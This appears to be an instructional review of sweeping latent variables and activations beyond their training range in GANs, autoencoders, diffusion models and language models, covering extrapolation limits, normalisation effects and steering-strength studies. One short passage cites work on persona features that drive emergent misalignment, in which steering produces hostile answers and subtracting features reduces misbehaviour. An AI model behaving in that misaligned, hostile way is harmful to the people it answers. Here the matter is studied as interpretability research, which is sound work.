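A stronger test would divide the standard deviation of the intervals between clicks by their mean, both for real codas with six to eleven clicks and for generated calls with the same number of clicks. If the generator has learned the rule, this ratio should fall at a similar rate in both sets as the number of clicks rises. If only the detector is responsible, the ratio should fall more slowly in the real codas, provided that their click times were annotated by hand.

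### Ranking real examples by their encoded value

The whale researchers had to decide what to look for in the recordings. A model with an encoder, a network that turns a real example into latent values, allows a more direct check. The experimenter encodes all the real examples, sorts them by one latent variable, and looks at both ends of the list. If a sweep suggests the variable controls brightness, for example, the real pictures at one end should be bright and those at the other dark.

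*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) included this step in a search for flaws in training data. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into latent values, and a decoder, which turns latent values back into an image. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the correct label but has nothing to do with the task, so a classifier that relies on it will fail on new data.

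One data set contains photographs of good lemons, bad lemons and empty backgrounds. An autoencoder trained on it had ten latent variables, and two rankings compared how well each variable separated the classes. One used the largest Wasserstein distance between the encoded values of any two classes, and the other used the weights of a simple classifier. Variable 2 came first in one ranking and second in the other.

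Müller and colleagues then varied variable 2 from −3.75 to 3.64, the lowest and highest values of any photograph in the set, and the lemon's distance from the camera changed. Close-up photographs tended to show bad lemons and distant ones good lemons, so a classifier could get many answers right from distance alone. As far as they know, no one had noticed this pattern before.

One way to confirm what a variable encodes is to find the real images with its lowest and highest values. This protects against mistakes by the decoder, because the decoder did not produce these images. It also requires no program to measure the property, since a person can look at the images and describe the difference.

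The examples at the two ends of the list can still differ in several ways at once. In a set of chest X-rays, one variable changed the patient's position, but the appearance of the lungs could change with it. It helps to look at examples from the middle of the list and to compare pairs that differ in only one candidate property.

The whale generator has no encoder, but its Q-network can similarly estimate the bits from a recording. Researchers could run it on the real codas and sort them by its score for bit 0, which would connect the sweep to the recordings without anyone choosing a property first. The Q-network was trained only on generated calls, so its scores for real codas may be unreliable. Researchers could check this with bit 1, whose score should rise with the number of clicks.

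If the scores pass that check, someone who doesn't know the ranking for bit 0 could label the 50 codas at each end of it as a-codas or i-codas. If one end were mostly a-codas and the other mostly i-codas, that would be much stronger evidence linking the bit to the two types than the present match is. Comparing the tags' depth records for the codas at the two ends would show whether the generator had encoded depth instead.

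## Applying the procedure to image models, autoencoders and language models

The procedure works on other kinds of model, but what counts as outside the training range depends on the model's design. A normally distributed latent variable has no fixed limits, unlike a label coded as 0 or 1. Some networks rescale their input, which shrinks large values. In language models, experimenters push values inside the network beyond their usual range instead of changing its inputs.

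### Exaggerated and opposite facial expressions

Cheung and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the Toronto Faces Database, which has 102,236 grey-scale pictures of 48 by 48 pixels. Only 4,178 are labelled with one of seven expressions. The encoder produces seven expression variables, which are trained to match the label, and 793 other variables for everything else. A penalty on the covariance between the two groups keeps information about the expression out of the 793, which mainly encode the person's identity.

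The researchers set one expression's variable to a value between −5 and 5 and the other six to zero. At 5, the expression was greatly exaggerated, and at −5, the face showed an abstract opposite. Eyes or a mouth that were open at one extreme were closed at the other, and a smile became a frown. This happened for every expression, although the labels contain no opposites.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the decoder has learned a meaningful continuum of expressions. A linear response would explain part of the result, because lowering the variable would subtract the pattern of light and dark that raising it adds, and subtracting a pattern that opens the mouth tends to close it. They also show only example pictures and do not measure how far the mouth opens at each value.

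This network's last layer is linear, so its output is unbounded and contrast can keep growing as a variable is pushed further. The seven expression variables add up to 1 in training, so the middle of the sweep, where all seven are zero, is also outside the training range.

An autoencoder's other variables have no preset limits, so the experimenter has to encode real examples and record the values to find their usual range. In a version of the network for handwritten digits, the two free variables had a roughly normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.35. A value of 1, which is ordinary in a GAN, would be almost three standard deviations from the mean.

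### Rotating and widening digits

Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on handwritten digits using two continuous codes, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, along with a ten-valued code and 62 noise variables. One continuous code rotated the digit and the other changed its width. When the researchers swept each continuous code from −2 to 2, beyond its training range, the digits kept leaning or widening and stayed legible. Stroke thickness and style also changed, so neither code controlled geometry alone.

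This extrapolation is small compared with those used on speech. Chen and colleagues showed their three-dimensional faces only at values from −1 to 1, so the digits are their clearest evidence of orderly output outside the training range.

Batch normalisation follows most of this generator's layers, so anyone repeating the sweep should normalise with the averages stored from training. Using the current batch's statistics instead may remove much of the effect of moving the latent variable outside its training range.

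Chen and colleagues also selected which pictures of faces and chairs to publish. For each property, they showed whichever of five runs most resembled earlier results obtained with labels. The chair codes for rotation and width came from networks trained with different weights on the continuous code's information term, 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The same data can therefore yield a code for either property, depending on the training settings and perhaps on the random start.

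### How far edits of photographs can go

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, started from a known change, such as zooming in, and searched for a way to produce it. Their main generator was BigGAN, trained on photographs from 1,000 categories. Instead of pushing one latent variable, they pushed all of them together along a direction *w*, which they found by minimising

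$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z + \alpha w),\ \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\right]$$

Here α is the size of the change, the edit is ordinary image processing such as cropping and enlarging, and 𝓛 measures the difference between two images. Fitting one direction took 20,000 random latent vectors, and the same direction worked for every category. When a property is spread over many variables, this method can replace the search for a single one, but it only finds properties that an experimenter can already produce by editing images.

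Pushing further along a direction eventually made the image stop changing or become unrealistic. A Persian cat, for example, stopped growing at a certain size. Vertical shifts worked up to about 150 pixels and zooms up to a factor of eight. Beyond these points, the generated images had a higher Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much their statistics differ from those of real images.

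Jahanian and colleagues fitted the zoom direction using zoom factors of up to four. The latent step is proportional to the logarithm of the factor, so an eightfold zoom takes only 1.5 times the largest step used in fitting (own calculation). The speech generators tolerated much larger latent values relative to their training range.

The same step also had different effects in different categories. A direction for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another turned red sports cars blue but did not recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the photographs. General effects of a large input can't easily explain these differences, because the network, the direction and the step were the same in each comparison.

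To measure the influence of the data, Jahanian and colleagues sampled 100 categories and generated 200 images of each at both ends of a direction. They compared the distance between the means at the two ends, for the property that the direction changes, with the spread of that property in real photographs. They limited the step so that FID stayed below 22. The table gives the correlations, including those for a curved path through latent space, which a small network computes step by step.

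| Path | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Categories with more varied photographs allowed larger changes, but this variety accounts for only 8% to 36% of the variation between categories in the size of the change (the squares of these correlations). Categories also differ in other ways, such as how reliably the program that measured size and position detects the object.

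In a second experiment, Jahanian and colleagues trained a DCGAN on handwritten digits, once with the original images and once with shifted, zoomed and rotated copies added. With the original images, large pushes made the digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another. With the extra copies, the digits kept their shape and matched the intended edit more closely. This comparison supports the view that the training data limit how far a push can go, and it is the kind of control that the whale study lacks. However, on CIFAR10, a set of more complex pictures, none of the training methods gave realistic edits.

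A property that appears at an extreme setting may be absent from the training data, as with the generated word *start*. StyleGAN, another image generator, produced green faces when pushed along a colour direction, although its training photographs contain no naturally green faces.

### The length of the whole latent vector

BigGAN's latent variables follow a normal distribution, so training occasionally includes values as large as 4.5, though only about seven times in a million. The length of the whole vector is much more predictable. In *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018) derive it from the squared length, which is the sum of *D* squared values:

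$$\|z\|^2 = z_1^2 + \dots + z_D^2$$

The square of a standard normal variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum of *D* independent squares has a mean of *D* and a variance of 2*D*. The vector's length is the square root of this sum, which is about √*D* with a standard deviation of about 0.7, whatever the value of *D*. (The paper prints a variance of 1 for this case, but its general formula gives 1/2.) With 100 variables, nearly all vectors have a length between 8 and 12, so they lie near a shell around the origin.

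Vectors of variables drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in WaveGAN, also lie mostly in a thin shell. With 100 variables, the vector's length averages about 5.8, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The table shows how setting one variable to an extreme value changes the typical length (own calculation).

| Value of the pushed variable | Length, other 99 normally distributed | Length, other 99 drawn from −1 to 1 |
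|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 4.5 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| 25 | 26.9 | 25.7 |

Setting one latent variable to 4.5 makes the input vector only 1.3 standard deviations longer than average if the inputs are normally distributed, but about six if they are uniformly distributed. A value used with a speech generator may therefore be much less extreme in an image generator, so the experimenter should record the vector's length as well as the value.

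Leśniak and colleagues tested latent vectors of unusual length on a DCGAN trained on photographs of celebrities. Like WaveGAN, it used ReLU layers, a final tanh and no batch normalisation. Vectors far outside the shell gave unrealistic images with heavily saturated colours, which the researchers attribute to large values passing through the ReLU layers to the tanh. They do not give a length at which the faces become unrealistic.

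Vectors inside the shell, even close to the centre, still gave recognisable faces, but these were less varied than usual and appeared there only late in training. Pushing a vector outwards and shrinking it are therefore not equivalent tests, although both take it outside the region that training covers.

In another experiment, they trained a generator with 50 of its 100 latent variables always at zero. After training, they set the other 50 to zero and drew the unused 50 at random, and the generator still produced sensible faces. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on a variable that is always zero keep their random starting values. The unused variables could not have encoded anything, so sensible output alone does not show that the variables being changed have encoded something.

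The trained biases and later layers presumably produced the face, much as they do near the centre of the shell. When Leśniak and colleagues tripled the values of the 50 variables and added them to ordinary vectors, the images could become unrealistic. A recognisable output at a moderate push is therefore weak evidence that the pushed variable encodes anything. The strength of this evidence differs between networks, since random input to the later layers of the speech generators gave almost no speech.

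### Image models that rescale their input

Some image generators fix the length of the latent vector. In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), the latent vectors are random points on a 512-dimensional hypersphere, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a sphere's surface. StyleGAN, from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), also normalises its input.

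Suppose the fixed length is √512, or about 22.6, which is the typical length of a vector of 512 normal variables. The table shows how much of a push remains after rescaling (own calculation).

| Value set by the experimenter | Value after rescaling | Remaining size of the other variables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 98% |
| 25 | 16.8 | 67% |
| 100 | 22.1 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 22.6 | 2% |

Because of the rescaling, raising the value from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the pushed variable, so the output levels off. An experimenter could mistake this for a limit in the data.

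It is clearer to sweep the angle. If *R* is the fixed length, *u* the direction of the other variables and *e* the direction of the pushed one, the vector at angle θ is

$$z(\theta) = R(u\cos\theta + e\sin\theta)$$

The pushed variable is zero at 0 degrees, and all the other variables are zero at 90 degrees. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) uses a similar method on a hypersphere, repeating the previous step and then projecting the result back onto the surface. Such a sweep stays on the surface but can still reach points that training almost never covered, such as a vector with all its length in one variable.

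Newer models may have fewer untrained regions in their latent space. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) adds noise to the latent vectors during training so that they spread over the entire spherical latent space. If this works as intended, no direction is outside the training range.

StyleGAN has a second latent vector that can be swept. A mapping network of eight layers turns the normalised input into an intermediate vector *w*, which has no fixed length and controls the later layers. Karras and colleagues measured how well a flat boundary in each latent space separates images by 40 attributes, such as whether the face is male or female. Lower scores are better. The input of a traditional generator scored 10.78, and StyleGAN's *w* scored 3.79. When they added a mapping network to the traditional generator, the score of its input worsened to 170.29, while its new intermediate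 vector scored 6.52. In a generator with a mapping network, sweeping the raw input is therefore likely to change many properties at once, and *w* is the better choice.

The range of *w* has to come from measurement, by passing many random inputs through the mapping network. Karras and colleagues moved *w* relative to its average value:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At ψ = 1 the image is unchanged, and at ψ = 0 every face becomes the same average face. Negative values give an "anti-face", with a different viewpoint, age, colouring and hair length, and often a different gender. As with the negative expressions, reversing a direction reverses what it adds. This sweep can't isolate a single property, because ψ scales all of *w*.

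Large values of *w* don't simply accumulate either. At each layer, StyleGAN normalises every channel *x* before applying a scale *y*ₛ and an offset *y*_b calculated from *w*:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = y_s\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + y_b$$

If a push makes all scales and offsets ten times as large, the next layer's normalisation divides out the increase. The push still changes the balance between channels, but its overall size affects the image only through the last layer.

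StyleGAN also adds separate noise images for fine detail such as hair, and these images lie near their own shell. *PULSE* (2020) reports that adjusting the noise to fit a target image tended to move it off this shell and produce unrealistic pictures.

### Unused variables in a variational autoencoder

In a variational autoencoder, the experimenter pushes the decoder's latent variables, and some of them may do nothing at any value. The encoder gives each variable a mean μ and a variance *s*² for every example, and training draws the value from that distribution. To keep the values close to a standard normal distribution, training charges a cost for each variable:

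$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and *s*² = 1, in which case the variable is noise that carries no information about the example. A variable with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.2, so it has to improve the reconstruction by at least that much to be worth using (own example).

The encoder leaves a latent variable as noise if no property improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty for encoding it. Any weight the decoder gives to this noise adds reconstruction error, so training shrinks those weights towards zero. Even setting the variable to 10 then barely changes the output.

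An autoencoder's unused variables have small weights, unlike the variables that Leśniak and colleagues held at zero, whose weights stayed random and could still alter the image. To find unused variables, the experimenter can encode a few hundred real examples and check whether each variable's mean varies between them. If the mean barely varies, the experimenter should leave that variable out of the sweep. An effect that appears only at enormous values probably comes from the small weights that remain.

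### Pushing features inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions in these activations that correspond to a topic or a behaviour. Some of them use a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations from a small number of active features at a time. To steer the model, they add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h*:

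$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Setting a language model's activations outside the range they reach on ordinary text is a related practice but not the same procedure, because activations are normally computed by earlier layers rather than set as inputs.

In 2024, Anthropic fixed a feature of its model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed activation. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and at this setting the model described itself as the bridge. This made the feature's subject obvious, but testing a single setting does not show at what activation the effect starts or how much output quality declines.

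Later work varied the steering strength: *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and used automated evaluators to score each answer for the intended trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait was usually strongest at low to moderate coefficients and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at high coefficients. Only a minority of traits, such as formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. An experimenter who tested only the highest coefficient could conclude that most directions have very little effect.

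The [s] network showed no such decline, and a larger push kept producing more of the sound. Normalisation is a likely reason for the difference. Many language models rescale the activations before each layer uses them, so as α grows, the rescaled activations approach the direction *v* whatever the prompt was. If the push applies to every token, the model's predictions approach a single fixed distribution, and the text loses its connection to the question (own derivation). *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a more general account, in which activations from ordinary text lie near a surface and the later layers become less reliable as steering moves the activations away from it. The fall in reliability with distance is an assumption of the paper's model.

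The direction of the push can also affect coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared pushes that strengthen a trait with pushes that suppress it, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when the researchers induced an extreme persona than when they steered towards neutral answers. Declines on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the collapse, so researchers need to score the steered text itself.

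Answer length does not reliably indicate a loss of coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B made the answers less coherent at high coefficients without making them longer. Cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose further under uniform steering but not under two other methods, which moved the activations much less.

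Papers measure strength in different units, so there is no common value at which text degrades. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures it relative to the typical size of activations at the layer, which makes the scale easier to apply elsewhere. The researchers first tested 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 that most strongly produced the behaviour of interest, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent by their score. A push at right angles to the original activations turns them by about 22 degrees at a strength of 0.4 and about 37 degrees at 0.75 (own calculation).

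That rule sets a separate limit for each feature and makes the choice of strength reproducible, whereas *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

Even when the text stays coherent, steering may suggest a role that the feature does not normally have. For example, a direction might produce hostile answers when pushed but play no part when the model is hostile without steering. To test this, the experimenter can find text in which the feature is naturally active, reduce its activation, and see whether the behaviour weakens. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes a version of this test, subtracting features from models that already behaved badly, under the same limit on incoherence. Sweeping the feature between zero and its highest natural activation would add a test equivalent to staying inside the training range.

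### Strong steering of image models

Researchers similarly steer diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps. *MidSteer* (2026) reports a test of an existing method, CASteer, at strengths from 1 to 5. The aim was to replace violence with peace in pictures without changing other content. The table gives scores for how well the pictures matched each concept.

| Strength | Violence prompts: match to violence | Violence prompts: match to peace | Peace prompts: match to violence | Peace prompts: match to peace | Peace prompts: FID |
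|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.8 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 63.5 | – |
| 1 | 60.5 | 50.1 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 81.6 |
| 3 | 55.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 147.4 |
| 5 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 181.1 |

At strength 5, pictures for violent prompts matched peace better than violence, as intended, but pictures for peaceful prompts came to match violence better than peace. Anyone who checked only the violent prompts would have judged the strongest setting the best. A sweep of an internal direction therefore needs control prompts that the change should not affect, including some for the opposite concept.

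### Ranges and hazards by type of model

| Model | What is pushed | Usual range | Extreme values used | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with labels | Expression variable | 0 to 1 | −5 to 5 | Opposites may come from subtracting a pattern |
| InfoGAN | Continuous code | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Batch normalisation can cancel the push |
| BigGAN | Direction across all latent variables | Zoom factors up to 4 in fitting | Zoom factors beyond 8 | The image stops changing or becomes unrealistic |
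| DCGAN with normal inputs | Whole latent vector | Length near 10 for 100 variables | Lengths far above 10 | Saturated colours |
| Generator with normalised input | Angle of the latent vector | Fixed length | Up to 90 degrees (suggested) | Rescaling hides large values |
| StyleGAN's intermediate vector | Distance from the average, ψ | 0 to 1 | Below 0 | Many properties change together |
| Variational autoencoder | Latent variable | Measured on encoded examples | Beyond the measured values | Unused variables show nothing |
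| Language model | Feature or direction in the activations | Activations on ordinary text | Ten times the highest activation; coefficients up to 20 | Incoherent text that ignores the prompt |
| Diffusion model | Direction in the activations | No steering | Strengths of 1 to 5 | Unrelated or opposite content changes too |
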